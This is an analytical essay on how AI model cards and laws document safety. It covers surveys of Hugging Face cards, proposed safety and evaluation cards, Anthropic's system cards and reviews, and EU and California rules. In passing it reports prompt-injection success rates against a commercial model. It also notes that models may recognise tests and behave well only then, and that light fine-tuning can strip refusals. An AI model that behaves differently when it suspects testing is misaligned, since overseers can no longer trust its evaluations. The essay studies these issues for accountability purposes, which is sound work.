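None of these statements includes an unsafe rate, an over-refusal rate or the conditions of a safety test. In most of the warnings, developers say only that a model "can" or "may" do something, which would be true even if it did so only once in a million answers.

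Suppose that the developer of an imaginary chat model, Example-7B-Chat, wanted to replace the sentence "This model can easily be prompted to generate harmful content" with something that other people could check. The new version might read as follows. **Every figure in it is invented.**

> Example-7B-Chat 1.0 gave substantial harmful help on 22 of the 440 plain requests in the March 2025 release of SORRY-Bench (5.0%, 95% interval 3.3% to 7.5%). It did so on 176 of 440 (40%, interval 36% to 45%) with the most effective of the benchmark's 20 rewordings. It refused 20 of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest (8.0%, interval 5.2% to 12.0%). Without web search, it answered 20% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 70% wrongly, and declined to answer the other 10%. We tested the 16-bit weights with the supplied chat template, no system prompt, a temperature of 0.6 and one answer per prompt. People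 labelled every answer to the plain and harmless requests, and SORRY-Bench's judge model labelled the answers to the reworded ones. We did not test longer conversations, languages other than English, or compressed versions. We recommend against offering this model to the public without a separate filter on its answers, and we recommend running these tests again after any change to the weights.

Another team could now check the card by running the same file under the same conditions. If it counted 44 unsafe answers to the plain requests, twice the developer's count, it would have good grounds to ask for a correction. The two teams might have labelled borderline answers differently, but they could compare those answers one by one.

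Reporting both unsafe rates also addresses the objection that a low figure would make users careless. The 5% rate applies to plain requests, while the 40% rate is closer to what a persistent attacker could get, so readers see both the improvement from tuning and its limits. A base model's card would need its own numbers, so it couldn't reuse the same paragraph.

To make such a statement, Ai2 would mostly have to break its single score into parts and describe the test conditions, since it already runs safety tests after each training stage. Arcee would have to publish the results of any tests it has already run, or run some first.

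## Is that documentation adequate, and what does the law require?

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release every model with a model card, a document of one or two pages that gives the model's intended uses, the uses it isn't suited to and its test results. One case that motivated the proposal was that of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Companies published little about how well such systems worked for different people, so people discovered the errors only after the systems were in use.

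Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to break down their results by group and by condition. Their two sample cards were for single-purpose models, a smile detector and a toxicity classifier. A chat model does thousands of jobs, so its developer has to choose which failures to measure, but breaking down the results is still useful. For example, some of the models that Zbib and colleagues trained refused far fewer harmful requests in Latin-letter Arabic than in the main test, a difference that a single average would hide.

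### What surveys of model cards found

Few developers followed the proposal closely. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied Hugging Face as it stood in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%.

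The 100 most-downloaded models did better, with limitations sections on 39% of their cards and evaluation sections on 47%. But 89.2% of those limitations sections contained a disclaimer (for example, that the model isn't intended for production), which cautions users without describing what goes wrong.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards affect how many people download a model. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers compared each model's downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards to account for general trends. Downloads rose moderately, though more downloads don't mean safer use. Each card took only about 40 minutes to write, but measuring an unsafe rate properly takes longer than that.

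*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these models, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. Only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists what the developer forbids people to do with the model.

That last figure excludes Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. Chae and colleagues left the policy out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including it would raise the share to about 40%. Leaving it out makes sense if the question is what users learn when they download a model.

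The figure of 75.2% is much less informative than it looks. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words in 12 categories of risk, and a card with safety-specific fields is probably one that contains at least one such word. Their list for chemical, biological and nuclear risks includes any word that starts with "capabilit", their list for environmental impacts includes "environment", and their list for obscene and abusive content includes "synthetic". Consider this sentence:

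> This model shows strong coding capabilities in a Python environment after training on synthetic data.

It would count towards those three categories and towards information security, whose list also includes "capabilities". So many of the 256 cards that matched the category for chemical, biological and nuclear risks may never discuss weapons. Yet the sentence "The model refused 415 of the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench" contains none of the listed words. If the list is good, counting words can show that a card omits a subject, but not that its content is specific, correct or useful.

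Chae and colleagues measured documentation depth by the same word counts and found that the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the counted words, while Qwen's contained few.

This need not contradict the earlier survey, in which the most popular models had fuller cards. Liang and colleagues compared the top 100 with tens of thousands of models, many of them hardly used, whereas all 500 models in the newer sample are popular. Popularity may distinguish serious projects from abandoned ones but not predict which serious developers document risks.

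*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar imbalance between technical and safety information in a smaller survey of 100 cards. Over 90% of the cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while about 60% mentioned uses the model isn't meant for. A far larger share of cards covered evaluation than Liang and colleagues found, but the samples and methods differ too much for the two figures to establish a trend.

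### A proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose that developers of open models publish a separate safety card. The card first lists basic facts such as the model's name, training compute and intended uses. It then covers the model's heritage, meaning the base model it came from and any other models that wrote its training data or judged its answers. The developer then ticks the training stages the model went through, including SFT, preference training and safety-specific tuning, and states whether people or machines supplied the feedback.

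In the next part of the card, the developer reports how the model responds to direct harmful requests, paraphrased requests, role-play, conversations that escalate over several turns, and jailbreaks. The developer also gives the number of prompts and names any judge model used in these tests. The remaining parts list known failures and what has not been tested. A final notice states that the results apply only to this checkpoint and that anyone who modifies the model must update or replace the card.

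Answering these questions would fill gaps in the documentation of lightly tuned models. Arcee AI would have to say whether Trinity-Large-Preview had preference training, which is unclear from its current documents. People who publish compressed or fine-tuned copies could no longer just paste in the original model card. The source of training data can matter even when the data looks harmless. Blank and colleagues showed that Olmo 3 picked up a habit of giving in to users from the model that wrote the preferred answers it was trained on.

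However, the template prioritizes a model's history over measurements of its behavior. Benchmark results are optional, and Chae and colleagues state that leaving them out doesn't invalidate the card. That priority is hard to defend for this kind of model, because a reader can't work out from a model's history how often it fails. When Lu and colleagues gave copies of one small model the same tuning, the copies lost different amounts of their refusal behavior. The template also has no field for the system prompt, the sampling temperature or over-refusal, so a developer could complete every field without disclosing that the model refuses every request.

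Chae and colleagues answer several objections to their plan, including that it would burden companies without informing anyone, as compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often do. They reply that model cards, unlike privacy notices, have technically capable readers, and that voluntary documentation may prevent stricter regulation. The first reply is only partly convincing, because hobbyists download models too. The template is also several pages long, and a small team would have to test many kinds of attack to complete it. A short card with three well-measured rates might be more useful than a long one full of boxes marked "not tested".

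Critics also doubt that developers will report their own faults honestly. Chae and colleagues accept this as a general weakness of disclosure, but argue that selective reporting is harder to keep up if the card, the use policy and the licence must agree. Such agreement is weak evidence, since the same developer writes all three documents and a made-up refusal rate could fit them all. They also suggest independent audits and checks by the hosting platform, which address the problem directly. Open models suit these checks well because anyone can run the same weights again.

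Enforcement is the hardest problem. Most of the 500 models (61.4%) have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use the model for anything. A separate policy that forbids some uses conflicts with such a licence, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Chae and colleagues therefore want to write the use policy into a revised version of the Apache licence. They concede that developers can rarely detect violations, let alone sue over them, so they also propose other measures, such as making users acknowledge the safety information before a download and removing models from a platform after repeated misuse. These measures would reach people who use Hugging Face, but wouldn't have reached anyone who got Mistral's first model through its magnet link.

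### Evaluation Cards

Another proposal would require less work from developers. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue that forms people must complete by hand duplicate effort, and that few developers have adopted them. Their system gathers results that developers and outside testers have already published, matches the different names for the same model or benchmark, and shows what is missing.

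The system gives each score a full path instead of just a benchmark name. For a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, the path runs from a particular collection of benchmarks to the 500-question version of the test, its advanced problems, and finally accuracy as the measure. The system then reports, without grading, whether somebody could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it is comparable with other results. If a prompt setting is missing, the summary mode reports in a plain sentence that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model.

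Reuel and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature setting. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. In these cases, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers supplied none.

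For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for random error. If two teams each tested a model on 200 different prompts and its true unsafe rate was 10%, their results would differ by more than five percentage points about 8% of the time. Chance alone is unlikely to explain disagreement in about half the cases. Different test settings are a likely cause, and most reports leave those settings out.

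The collection contains mostly English benchmarks and leans towards large, advanced models, so its percentages may not hold for small tuned ones. It is also limited to tests that somebody has run. For a model like Trinity-Large-Preview, whose developer has published no safety results, an Evaluation Card could show that the information is missing but not supply it. The safety card at least prompts the developer for an answer. The two could be used together, with the developer measuring the rates and describing the training, and the shared system recording the settings and any conflicting results.

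### What a commercial system card adds

Large companies publish far more. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had 212 pages and included failure rates under stated conditions, which most open-model cards lack. VentureBeat reported its figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

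A reader can work out from those numbers that some attacks must have been much harder than others, which no general warning could convey. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost always produce at least one success, yet about a fifth of the attacks never succeeded. The safeguards helped, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, also reports where the model got worse. Compared with Opus 5, it responded harmlessly to single harmful requests slightly less often, mainly when they involved illegal substances. In longer conversations it handled biological weapons better, but surveillance and influence operations worse. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the safeguards that customers get, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate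 of the models compared. The executive summary makes these comparisons without giving the underlying rates, but they are specific enough for a customer to know what to test.

In the same summary, Anthropic describes the risk it thinks remains. It treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, and rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) as low. It also says it has temporarily widened its filters' safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms.

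Much of the protection comes from safeguards outside the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8 and has added a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. An openly released model has such safeguards only if the person who deploys it adds them, so an equally detailed card for an open model would have to describe what the weights do without those safeguards.

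A company's announcement of a model can be more flattering than the model's card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model the company's best yet on an automated audit of behaviour, but notes that the company's alignment testing still has limits. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) reports that this audit covered about 2,000 scenarios and that attempts to exceed set limits fell by about 85% compared with Opus 5. That fall is hard to interpret without a starting rate, because it could be a drop from 20% to 3% or from 1% to 0.15%.

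Outsiders could check only some of this. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API for ten business days before release. It studied whether the model could greatly speed up AI research but did not assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

METR staff had even less information for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's internal report from August. They had no independent evidence against which to check the company's claims. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

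The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test could score well on any audit, and outsiders without access to the weights have few ways to investigate. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that the autonomy tests in the previous model's card were saturated, so Anthropic was relying on impressions.

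Customers may also find it harder to test Opus 5.5 themselves, because Opus 4.8 may answer their cybersecurity requests instead. Anyone can download the Olmo 3 checkpoint, remove the system prompt and repeat the test. This makes claims about the open model easier to check, even though the commercial model's card contains much more information.

### Documentation duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires some documentation from developers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Article 53 gives these developers, which the Act calls providers, four main duties. They must

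- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information about the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Act as passed in 2024 allowed the European Commission to fine providers from August 2026, and gave providers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

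The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, which is mandatory. The Code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which Chae and colleagues describe as a kind of model card. By their summary, it covers the training data and its sources, capabilities and limitations, copyright, and intended uses and restrictions. Nothing in that list specifically requires an unsafe rate or an over-refusal rate. Providers don't have to publish the completed form, but they share parts of it with companies that build on the model, and with regulators on request.

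Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties only if the licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights along with information about the architecture and how to use the model. Chae and colleagues point out that a model card can often satisfy that last condition. The copyright policy and the training-data summary remain compulsory.

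Open weights alone don't qualify a model for the exemption. A licence that permits only research, for example, isn't free and open-source in this sense. Advice on a model card, such as Zephyr's, doesn't affect the exemption. Adding a use policy to the licence, as Chae and colleagues recommend, could put the exemption at risk if the restrictions are too broad.

The exemption also does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication). Providers of these models must produce all the documentation Article 53 requires, whatever the licence. They must also test their models, including with adversarial prompts, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

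### Who is responsible after fine-tuning?

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the documentation duties cover only the modification.

Light preference tuning uses far less than a third of the original training compute. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model, trained on about 6 trillion tokens, that gives roughly 2.5 × 10²³ operations. If a small team ran DPO on this model with 260,000 pairs of answers, at 1,000 tokens per answer, it would process 520 million tokens. DPO takes about eight operations per parameter per token, because the frozen copy of the model has to process the text too. The tuning would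 therefore take 520 million × 7 billion × 8, or 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is about 0.01% of the original training compute.

The team would therefore have no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model, even if its tuning removed most of the model's refusals. Yet Qi and colleagues undid most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training with a handful of training steps. Computing power is a very poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety, though it may be a sensible measure of how much the modification adds to the model's abilities. A company that builds the tuned model into a product for a sensitive use, such as hiring, may have separate duties under the Act's rules for AI systems.

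### California's rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Any developer releasing such a model must publish a report of basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise the results for each new model. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Telling one person a lethal dose of a painkiller is dangerous, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to publish how often a model does it.

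Another California law, AB 2013, covers much smaller models because it has no compute threshold. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems for public use to publish information about their training data. It also applies to people who substantially change a system by fine-tuning it. A small team could therefore have to describe its preference pairs, but it would not have to report how training on them affected the model's safety.

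The table applies the EU's general-purpose rules and SB 53 to five models, assuming that each has a qualifying open licence and that its developer releases it in both the EU and California. The last two models are hypothetical. The compute figures are estimates from the formula above, using active parameters.

| Model | Training compute | EU duties | SB 53 duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manacá, 1.7 billion parameters | 4 × 10²⁰ | Probably none | None |
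| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 2.5 × 10²³ | Copyright policy; data summary | None |
| Trinity-Large, 13 billion active | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Copyright policy; data summary | None |
| 300 billion active, 20 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | All documentation; risk testing and incident reports | None |
| 1 trillion active, 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | All documentation; risk testing and incident reports | Release report; risk framework and results if revenue is over $500 million |

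Manacá probably has no obligations under the EU rules, because the Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training operations as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model. Its developers still published refusal rates with confidence intervals. Trinity-Large has about 200 times as many total parameters, yet Arcee AI could meet both sets of duties in the table without publishing any safety results. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so models of that size will stay below it for the foreseeable future.

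The thresholds may change. The AI Act lets the Commission revise the 10²⁵ figure without new legislation, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.
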